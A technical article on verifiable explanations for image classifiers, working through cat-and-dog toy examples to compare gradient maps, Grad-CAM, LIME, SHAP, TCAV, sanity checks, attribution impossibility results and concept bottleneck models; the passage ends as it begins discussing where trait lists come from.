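# Verifiable explanations for image classifier decisions

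## What an explanation claims and what can be checked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled pictures, and nobody can tell just by reading the learned numbers why a particular picture received its class. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain such decisions. The explanation may be a heat map over the picture, a few similar pictures from the training set, or a list of traits, which are visual features a person can describe and look for, such as slit pupils. An explanation is verifiable if somebody other than its maker can test it by looking at the picture, experimenting on the classifier or proving a theorem about it. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal "right to explanation" in article 86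 of the European Union's AI Act.

*Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, by Wan, Wang and Chen, starts from how people answer the question "Why do you think this is a cat?" A person points to an ear and a paw, says that the ear is pointed and the paw is fluffy, and adds that cats usually have these features. A classifier can produce an explanation of the same form, but its claims about the animal and its claims about the program need different tests.

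### From pixels to a class

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue light. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $A$, adds a list of constants $b$ and applies a simple function $f$. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes the result as $f(Ax+b)$. The function $f$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network classifies most of the training pictures correctly.

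Engineers divide the classifier's layers into an encoder and a head. The encoder, which holds nearly all the layers, turns the pixels into an internal vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that usually have no names. The head, often a single layer, turns the internal vector into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Many networks end with the softmax function, $y_i = e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and leaves their order unchanged. If cat and dog are the only classes, scores of 3.0 for cat and 0.6 for dog become 0.92 and 0.08.

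CLIP, a model from OpenAI, puts language in the place of the fixed head. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet, so that pictures and texts land in one shared vector space. The measure of closeness in that space is cosine similarity,

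$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Training raised the similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered it between that picture and the other texts in a batch of 32,768. To classify a photo, a user encodes the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and takes the one that lies closer to the photo. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known network, without any of the 1.28 million examples on which that network had trained.

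The phrase can also describe a trait. The similarity between the photo and "an animal with slit pupils" then serves as a trait score, which measures how strongly the trait is present without anyone having to label pupils. These scores are easy to misread because even a good match has a cosine similarity far below 1. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that CLIP scores for matching pictures and texts in four large collections cluster around 30 after scaling, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3 at CLIP's maximum scaling factor of 100.

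A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can name an image's class and write a reason for it in the same reply. Usually, an image encoder feeds a small network, the projector, which converts image features into vectors that the language model accepts as input. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a projector of 50 million parameters (learned numbers) that joins an encoder of 400 million to a language model of 743 billion.

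### Five claims about one cat

Consider a photograph of a domestic cat, taken from the front in bright daylight. Its pupils are narrow vertical slits, its whiskers are long and its muzzle is short. Around its neck is a thin red collar with a bell. A classifier that knows two classes, cat and dog, answers "cat" and gives the explanation "slit pupils, long whiskers, no long muzzle, therefore cat". That sentence makes five claims:

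- Presence: the traits are in the picture as stated. The pupils are slits, the whiskers are long and there is no long muzzle.
- Grounding: each trait score responds to the visual evidence that a person would look at for that trait. The slit-pupil score depends on the pupils.
- Faithfulness: the classifier reached its decision by the stated traits.
- Sufficiency: the stated traits settle the class for this classifier, whatever the other features do within a stated range.
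- Correctness of the rule: the traits settle the class in the world. An animal with slit pupils, long whiskers and no long muzzle is a cat.

A toy classifier makes it possible to break these one at a time. It computes four trait scores between 0 and 1 and decides from them alone, which makes it a small concept bottleneck model. For the photograph the scores are 0.9 for slit pupils ($s$), 0.8 for long whiskers ($w$), 0.1 for a long muzzle ($m$) and 0 for a hanging tongue ($t$). The head computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" as

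$$2s + w - 2m - 2t = 1.8 + 0.8 - 0.2 - 0 = 2.4$$

and answers "cat" if the lead is positive. Even a tongue score of 1 would leave a lead of 0.4, so the three stated traits settle the matter. Provided that the scores follow the traits they name, and that only grown domestic cats and dogs ever come before the camera, all five claims hold.

The physicist Gordon Love, in SBS's *Revealed*, describes domestic cats' pupils as varying from full circles in faint light to narrow slits in bright light. Suppose a cat sits in a dim room with wide oval pupils and the slit-pupil score is still 0.9. The score may be well grounded, rising as pupils narrow and falling when someone covers the eyes, but consistently too high. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between ranking examples correctly and giving them reliable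 numbers. The classifier used the score and the score determined the class, but the cat in this picture does not have slit pupils, so the explanation is wrong only about presence.

Grounding can fail even in a daylight photo where the slit pupils are plainly visible. The slit-eyed cats in the training images may have mostly worn bell collars, so that the slit-pupil score came to depend on the collar. Covering the eyes would then leave the score at 0.9, while covering the collar would lower it. The head still adds up the scores as the formula prescribes, so the explanation is faithful in the sense that it lists the scores that determined the decision, but the score labelled "slit pupils" actually measures the collar. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests for this fault by masking the image regions that belong to a trait and measuring how much the trait's score changes. In its audit of two systems, one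 guided by image segmentation and one by a vision-language model, the strength of the link between region and score varied from trait to trait, so a good result for whiskers is no evidence about pupils.

The toy classifier's explanation would be unfaithful if the classifier had a shortcut that output "cat" whenever there was a bell collar and computed the lead only when there wasn't, while a separate program read the trait scores and printed the usual explanation. For a cat with a bell collar, everything printed would be true, the scores would be grounded, and any animal with those three scores would be classified as "cat" with or without a collar. But the classifier would have classified this cat by its collar. Painting the collar out of the photograph would not reveal the fault, because the classifier would then use the traits and still output "cat". Adding the collar to a dog would reveal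 it, because the classifier would output "cat" for the dog.

Real classifiers rely on background cues. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained networks on images showing only the background, and the networks still chose the correct class out of nine in about 40 to 50 per cent of cases, against 11 per cent by chance. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a classifier that recognised daisies by the vegetation around them.

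Whether the three stated traits are sufficient for the answer depends on a single weight. If the head counts the tongue three times instead of twice, the lead for the photograph is still 2.4 and still comes from those three traits, since the tongue score is 0. But a picture with the same three scores and a tongue score of 1 has a lead of $-0.6$ and is classified as "dog". The explanation is faithful to how the first picture was classified, but it fits the second equally well, even though the second gets the opposite answer.

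The last claim is about zoology. Banks, Sprague and colleagues found in *Why do animal eyes have pupils of different shapes?* (2015) that land animals with vertically elongated pupils are very likely to be ambush predators active by day and night. According to the University of California's account of the study, *Pupil shape linked to animals' ecological niche* (2015), domestic cats fit that description and dogs have round pupils. Pupil shape therefore separates the two well in good light. But foxes also have slit pupils. A young fox with long whiskers and a still-short muzzle would satisfy the rule, and the classifier would call it a cat for exactly the reasons stated. Lions and tigers have round pupils, but they are not counterexamples, because the explanation claims only that the traits are enough for "cat", not that every cat has them.

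### Proof, measurement and inspection

A mathematical proof covers every case in a specified range. For the toy classifier, the proof takes one line. With the three stated scores fixed, the lead is $2.4 - 2t$, and since $t$ cannot exceed 1, the lead cannot fall below 0.4. Answering the same question for a range of pixel values means accounting for the whole encoder. This requires a network verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network for every input in a region.

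Every proof needs an exact statement to start from. Bollig observes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Robustness, the property that small changes to a picture do not change its class, is easy to define, and so is sufficiency. Presence and correctness cannot be defined this way because they concern pupils and animals, for which no formula exists. Grounding is hard to define too, since it refers to what a person would look at. A proof about trait scores takes the scores as given. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) derives bounds on how much a small set of trait scores reveals about the class, but states its guarantee only relative to the trait representation it starts with. The theorem would still hold if the slit-pupil score actually tracked the collar, even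 though the label "pupils" would then be wrong.

Experimenters can use test images to test claims that nobody can formalise. They can mask the eyes and watch the score, put the collar on a dog and watch the class, or count how often the rule holds in a few thousand labelled photographs. The result is a statistic about those images and manipulations, and it can miss rare exceptions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared verified explanations with those of Anchors and SIS, two established methods that look for sufficient features by sampling the alternatives. At most a quarter of the explanations from the sampling methods were sufficient.

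Faithfulness is also hard to measure because nobody can directly observe a network's "reasons" and compare them with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as erasing the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore depart from it somewhere.

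The natural way to test presence is for a person to look at the photograph and see whether the pupils are slits. This doesn't test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already have to understand the model, and would not need the explanation. Readers instead judge an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it sounds, and an explanation that cites the cat's eyes sounds just as convincing if the model relied on the collar.

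Success on one test also does not guarantee success on another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers to attend to the intended part of a picture. One method made the classifiers more robust to changes in a misleading cue but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations, which is how well the explanations captured what the classifiers were doing.

### Built in or post hoc, guaranteed or heuristic

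An explanation is post hoc if someone computes it afterwards for a classifier that wasn't designed to produce one. It is built in if the classifier produces it as a step in reaching its decision, as the toy classifier does with its trait scores. Either kind is guaranteed if there is a proof of at least one of its claims, usually sufficiency, and heuristic if there is none.

Building an explanation into a model does not guarantee that explanation, though debate often conflates the two distinctions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building explanations in, arguing that explaining opaque models after the fact tends to perpetuate bad practice and can cause serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the aim, but hold that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example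 is attention, a component of many networks that researchers had read as showing what matters to the model's output, until experiments cast doubt on this reading.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that computes post hoc explanations with a formal guarantee for a trained network. The guarantee limits how large the network can be. The method works on feed-forward networks with ReLU, and the largest in its experiments had hundreds of thousands of neurons and had been specially trained to make proofs easier.

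An explanation can be built into a classifier and still lack a guarantee. ProtoPNet compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are example patches learned from the training pictures, and feeds the similarities to a linear head. It justifies its answer by showing the prototypes that matched best. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. In the first picture, the strongest match is "royal beak", with a similarity of 8, and the class scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. In the second picture, the royal beak is again the strongest match, with the same similarity, but two emperor traits reach 6 and 7, and the scores are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet therefore gives the royal beak as its explanation for both pictures, although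 it assigns them to different species.

To remedy this, Soria and colleagues keep adding prototypes to the explanation until the head's arithmetic rules out every other class. The resulting explanation is both built in and guaranteed, but on six of the seven datasets they tried, it needed more than ten prototypes on average. The guarantee covers only similarities between vectors. They added the label "royal beak" by hand to make the example readable, so the proof would still hold if that prototype responded to snow.

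## Explaining a finished classifier after the fact

A team that already has an accurate classifier can compute explanations separately, without changing it. Suppose an ordinary network, which computes no trait scores, gives the photograph of the cat a probability of 0.92 for "cat". Most post hoc methods divide the credit for that number among parts of the picture. TCAV measures how the cat score depends on a trait the user chooses, and sentence generators write a reason in English to go with the answer.

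### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows how much the class score changes when each pixel value changes slightly. If $S(x)$ is the cat score for the picture $x$, the map is $E(x)=\partial S/\partial x$, which has one rate of change for every input number. A single backward pass through the layers computes all 150,528 rates, and a program displays the large ones as bright pixels.

These numbers are easier to understand in the toy classifier, with its four trait scores standing in for pixels. Its lead, $2s+w-2m-2t$, has the gradient $(2,1,-2,-2)$ for every picture. The hanging tongue's value is as large in magnitude as the slit pupils', even though this cat shows no tongue and so the tongue score contributed nothing. Multiplying each gradient value by its input gives the four terms of the lead, with 0 for the tongue. The product measures how much each trait contributed to the lead,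 while the gradient measures how much the lead would change if a trait score changed.

In a deep network the gradient can also vanish where it matters most. If the cat score has levelled off because the pupils are already very narrow, narrowing them further changes nothing, and the gradient is zero even if the pupils decided the matter. Integrated Gradients gets around this by collecting gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture $r$, usually black, to the real one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that assigns the pixel value $x_i$ the credit

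$$c_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S\big(r+u\,(x-r)\big)\,du,$$

where $\partial_i S$ is the gradient's entry for that pixel value and $u$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph.

With a black baseline, $x_i-r_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black slit pupil gets no credit even if the network relies on it. Another variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces finely detailed outlines.

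Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, whose encoders produce a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each number gives the strength of one learned pattern at one place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in a feature map $A^k$ and average the results to get a weight $\alpha_k$ for that map. They then add the maps up with these weights and replace negative totals with zero:

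$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. With two feature maps of weight 0.5 and −0.3, a cell where the patterns have strengths 4 and 1 gets $0.5\cdot 4-0.3\cdot 1=1.7$. A cell with strengths 1 and 3 gets −0.4, which becomes 0.

For a picture containing a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer", whereas Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both. But Grad-CAM's map is coarse. In the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a picture of the usual size, 224 by 224. A highlighted patch over the cat's face could come from the pupils, the eye colour or the whiskers.

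To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 pictures, one patch at a time, and recorded how much the class score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, which is weak but better than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues also altered the picture of the cat and the dog imperceptibly until the network classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the animals. The researchers count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible map of a cat can accompany a decision that the picture shows an airliner.

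### Hiding parts of the picture: LIME and SHAP

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, make many copies with random segments greyed out, and run the classifier on each copy. Then they fit a simple sum $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ to the results, where $z'_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises

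$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

in which $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class and $D$ the distance from the original picture, so that copies close to the original count for more. The segments with the largest weights are the explanation.

Suppose a classifier with the collar shortcut from the previous section is given a picture with just two segments, the eyes and the collar. Its probability of "cat" is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.70 with only the eyes visible, 0.90 with only the collar visible and 0.90 with both visible. If all four versions count equally and the sum may include a constant, the best fit is $0.25+0.30\,e+0.50\,c$, where $e$ and $c$ are 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden. For the complete picture this gives 1.05, which is above the true value of 0.90 and impossible for a probability. The fit is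 poor because the classifier ignores the eyes when the collar is visible, while the sum gives the eyes the same weight in every version. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear close to the picture, and they suggest reporting the error of the fit alongside the weights.

SHAP divides the credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages what a segment adds over all the subsets of other segments it could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the classical formula as

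$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all segments. With two segments, each subset has weight ½:

$$\phi_{\text{eyes}}=\tfrac12\,[(0.70-0.10)+(0.90-0.90)]=0.30,$$
$$\phi_{\text{collar}}=\tfrac12\,[(0.90-0.10)+(0.90-0.70)]=0.50.$$

These add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has three properties: the credits add up to the output, an absent feature gets none, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also show that LIME's fit yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights that force the sum to match the classifier's output exactly for the complete picture and the empty one.

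The 0.30 for the eyes is still easy to misread. It is the average of the 0.60 the eyes add when the collar is hidden and the 0 they add when it is visible. The collar is visible in the actual photograph, so covering the eyes would not change the classifier's output.

Real pictures have more segments, and 50 segments have over a quadrillion subsets, so programs test only a sample of them. Users also have to choose how to hide a segment. A grey patch over a cat's eyes makes a picture unlike any in the training data, and the classifier's answer to it may reveal little about ordinary pictures. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, replace the segments with whole objects and have an image generator remove them. According to an object detector, 98.1 per cent of the edited pictures met the request. Across text and image models, the change raised the fidelity of four methods, including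 LIME and a version of SHAP, by 56.8 per cent on average. The approach is well suited to removing a collar, but turning slit pupils into round ones is harder because the generator would have to leave the rest of the face unchanged.

### Testing for a trait: TCAV

A segment marks a region of the picture but doesn't name what it shows. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with a trait that the user names. To test for slit pupils, the user collects pictures that show them and pictures that don't, and records the network's internal vector for each. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of vectors. The trait direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the slit-pupil side.

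If $h(z)$ is the cat score as a function of the internal vector $z$, the sensitivity to the trait "slit pupils" is $\nabla h(z)\cdot v$, the rate at which the score changes as $z$ moves in the trait's direction $v$. For example, if $z$ has only two numbers, the gradient is $(3,-1)$ and $v$ is $(0.8,0.6)$, then the sensitivity is $2.4-0.6=1.8$, so the cat score rises as $z$ moves in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of cat pictures for which the sensitivity is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. Users repeat the procedure with random collections of pictures to see what score a meaningless direction would get.

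TCAV can therefore use a trait to explain a network that wasn't built with traits, but what the direction means depends on the images the user collected. If most of the slit-eyed cats in those images wear bell collars, $v$ will point partly towards collars. The score also describes cats in general, so it can be 0.9 even if the pupils played no part in the decision about this cat.

### Sentences written for a chosen label

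Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that does give explanations in the form "this is a cat because". They applied it to images of 200 species of North American birds. A classifier first chooses the species. A second network then takes the classifier's image features and the chosen species and writes a sentence word by word.

The sentence-writing network was trained to reproduce sentences that people had written about the same picture and to mention what sets the species apart. For the second aim, a third network predicted the species from the sentence alone, and the sentence-writing network received a reward equal to the probability assigned to the correct species. "A black bird" gets a low reward, while "a black bird with a red eye" gets a higher one because few species have red eyes.

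Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how a model reached its output, from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits that output. Their system produces only justifications. It chooses the class first, then generates a sentence to suit it. When they gave the sentence generator the label "painted bunting" for pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, both sentences named colours that the birds did not have. Correct labels also strongly influence the wording. A version given only the species name matched people's sentences slightly better than a version given only the picture, scoring 43.8 against 42.0 on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording. Given the cat in the dim room and the label "cat", such a generator could easily report slit pupils, because people describe cats that way.

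### Do the maps depend on the classifier?

A convincing heat map may highlight a cat's eyes only because they have sharp edges. Adebayo and colleagues devised two checks for this. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

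Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because they produced almost the same picture with random weights as with trained ones. An edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier, drew very similar outlines. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values lost all relation to the original, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible because the formula multiplies the gradient by the picture itself, so somebody judging by eye would have missed the difference between the trained network and the randomized one.

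Later work has not overturned the checks, but it has shown that their results depend on the pictures and on the measure of similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures that combined two objects, only one of which determined the label, and that the check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients there. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.963 after full randomisation, which would suggest a clear failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

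Some recent methods still do badly on randomisation checks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG network and found that SplitLRP's maps hardly changed, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. The paper treats the check as one diagnostic among others because randomising from the top down has known shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. Bigger networks don't consistently produce better explanations either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

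### What attribution cannot reveal

People usually read a high attribution value for the whiskers as a prediction that changing the whiskers should change the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this reading can fail completely for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the picture's score and the average score of the baseline pictures. Both are also linear, meaning that if a classifier adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

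A classifier with one input shows the problem. Suppose the input is a pixel's brightness, which is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, and the score is 0.6 for the photograph and 0.2 for the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in scores, 0.4. Around the photograph's brightness of 0.5, the score could be rising steadily, falling after a peak at a brightness of 0.4, or flat. The attribution is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the scores for the photograph and the baseline, not on how the score changes near the photograph. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

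In the general theorem, a user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses about the classifier near the picture, for instance that the score rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of choosing the second when that one is true. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading the attribution,

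$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing does equally well. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the possible classifiers include enough piecewise linear functions, a condition that moderately large ReLU networks meet. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes, since these are exactly what a gradient measures.

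Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst case may not be typical. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images, and tested whether attributions revealed which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance. On images, all five methods they tried, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, performed close to random guessing. But each image feature was a single pixel, which hardly affects most decisions. The result casts doubt on fine-grained maps, but it does not show that LIME would miss a larger feature, such as a whole collar.

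Their alternative is to ask the classifier directly. To find out whether a feature matters, change it at random $n$ times and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. This raises no false alarms, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the range of the change and $L$ the steepest slope the classifier can have. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five trials on one feature give 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together: for ten pixels it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90 per cent. Testing one named suspect is cheap, then, and searching for unknown ones is not.

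*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. For example, if slit pupils and bell collars nearly always appear together in the training pictures, one classifier can rely on the pupils and another, equally accurate, on the collars. Faithful rankings of their features will then differ. SHAP's top-ranked feature was unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

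### The case for post hoc explanation and Rudin's case against it

Post hoc methods explain a classifier without reducing its accuracy. Class Activation Mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, required changing the network's architecture and retraining it, which raised VGG's error on ImageNet from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. Grad-CAM explains the original network, so the error doesn't change. LIME and SHAP treat the classifier as a black box, so they work even on a commercial model whose owner shares only its outputs.

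After-the-fact explanations have also helped researchers find real faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested gender bias. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and a retrained network scored 90 per cent. The gender counts and the retraining confirmed the suspected bias. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 named snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

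Rudin still argues against relying on such explanations when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the classifier everywhere would be the classifier, so nobody would need both. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise write that a fully faithful explanation could be the entire description of the model. Any simpler explanation is wrong about some pictures, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them, which is the problem with the warm patch over the cat's face. Rudin recommends using a model that people can understand in the first place, and denies that this must reduce accuracy.

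Much depends on that denial, because the LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM papers all start from a tension between accuracy and interpretability. The three points of accuracy lost to Class Activation Mapping support that premise, but they come from one change to one early network. Whether a classifier that decides from traits must lose as much depends on its design. Other replies don't depend on accuracy. An auditor who has to judge somebody else's classifier cannot replace it with a better one. Ribeiro and colleagues add that vision systems built around detecting objects may be unable to report evidence that isn't part of an object, such as snow. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning also applies, because a model designed to be interpretable still has to pass a test of faithfulness.

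*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns the dispute into a mathematical question. A user starts with a set of functions that the classifier might be, learns its prediction for one case, and then learns the explanation. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining functions could label other cases. If the functions can be arbitrarily complex, several common explanations are uninformative, including gradients and counterfactuals (the nearest input with a different answer) for differentiable functions and SHAP for decision trees. They become informative when the functions' complexity is limited. For example, if the user knows how steep and how curved the function can be, the gradient at one point restricts the values nearby.

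The proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work, though they note that networks trained to resist small changes often have gradients that people can interpret. To the extent that the result carries over to images, it supports much of Rudin's argument, since explaining a classifier afterwards works only if the classifier was simple enough to begin with. It also suggests the compromise of limiting the network's steepness and then explaining it post hoc. But limiting steepness usually requires retraining, and the main attraction of post hoc explanation was that it avoided retraining.

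### Which of the five claims each method addresses

| Method | What it measures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients | Effect of pixel values on the class score | Faithfulness, in part |
| Grad-CAM | Regions whose patterns raise the class score | Faithfulness, in part |
| LIME, SHAP | Change in the output when segments disappear | Faithfulness, in part |
| TCAV | Effect on the class score of moving towards a trait | Faithfulness, for a class as a whole |
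| Sentence generators | Fit between the sentence, the picture and the label | Presence |

None of the maps can confirm "slit pupils, long whiskers, no long muzzle", because they contain no traits. They can help with grounding if the classifier has trait scores. Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, so a user can compute the map for the slit-pupil score instead of the cat score. If the collar is bright in that map, the user has a reason to cover it and test whether the score changes. The human reader has to judge whether the rule is correct, which requires knowing, for example, that snow in a photo does not make the animal a wolf. None of the methods in the table can establish sufficiency, since an average over hidden segments or a slope at one point cannot exclude every exception. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, use a network verifier to prove sufficiency.

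## Building a classifier that decides from named traits

Post hoc methods do not change the classifier, so they cannot make it decide by traits. A classifier that decides from traits such as "slit pupils" needs a list of traits, a network that scores each trait from the pixels, and a head that computes the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) calls this design a concept bottleneck model, because everything the head receives passes through the trait scores. Researchers had already used this approach to recognise faces and animals around 2009, but networks that went straight from pixels to classes soon became more accurate.

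### A cat-or-dog classifier with four traits

Take the daylight photograph of the cat with the red bell collar again. This time a concept bottleneck model checks it for slit pupils, long whiskers, a long muzzle and a collar. It scores each trait as 1 (present) or 0 (absent) and computes the lead of cat over dog as

$$4\cdot(\text{slit pupils})+2\cdot(\text{long whiskers})-4\cdot(\text{long muzzle})-1\cdot(\text{collar}).$$

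A positive total means "cat" and any other total means "dog". The photograph shows everything on the list except a long muzzle, so the total is $4+2-0-1=5$. The program can print the whole calculation as its explanation:

| Trait | Present? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Slit pupils | yes | +4 |
| Long whiskers | yes | +2 |
| Long muzzle | no | 0 |
| Collar | yes | −1 |
| **Total** | | **+5, cat** |

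The printout is complete because the head uses no other information. A long muzzle would have lowered the total from 5 to 1, so the muzzle was relevant despite the zero.

Three of the four weights reflect real differences between cats and dogs, but the collar's weight of −1 does not. It suggests that more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures and that the head learned this coincidence. With an ordinary network, someone has to suspect such a shortcut before testing for it. Here, the builder can see the collar's weight on the list and set it to 0, which raises the cat's total to 6.

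If every score is 0 or 1, the collar cannot change the answer. The other three contributions always add up to an even number, so a positive total is at least 2 and stays positive after the collar subtracts 1. With graded scores, the collar can change the answer. If a cat in a dim room gets 0.1 for slit pupils, 0.2 for whiskers and 0 for the muzzle, its total is 0.8 without a collar and −0.2 with one, so the collar changes the answer to "dog".

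The list of traits can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut is on it. If the builder had left out "collar", the network could still have learned to base the slit-pupil score partly on collars, and the weights would not have shown this.

### Where the trait list comes from

Anyone who knows cats and dogs could have written those four traits. A list for 200 bird species takes more work. The traits can come from human annotators, a language model or the training pictures.

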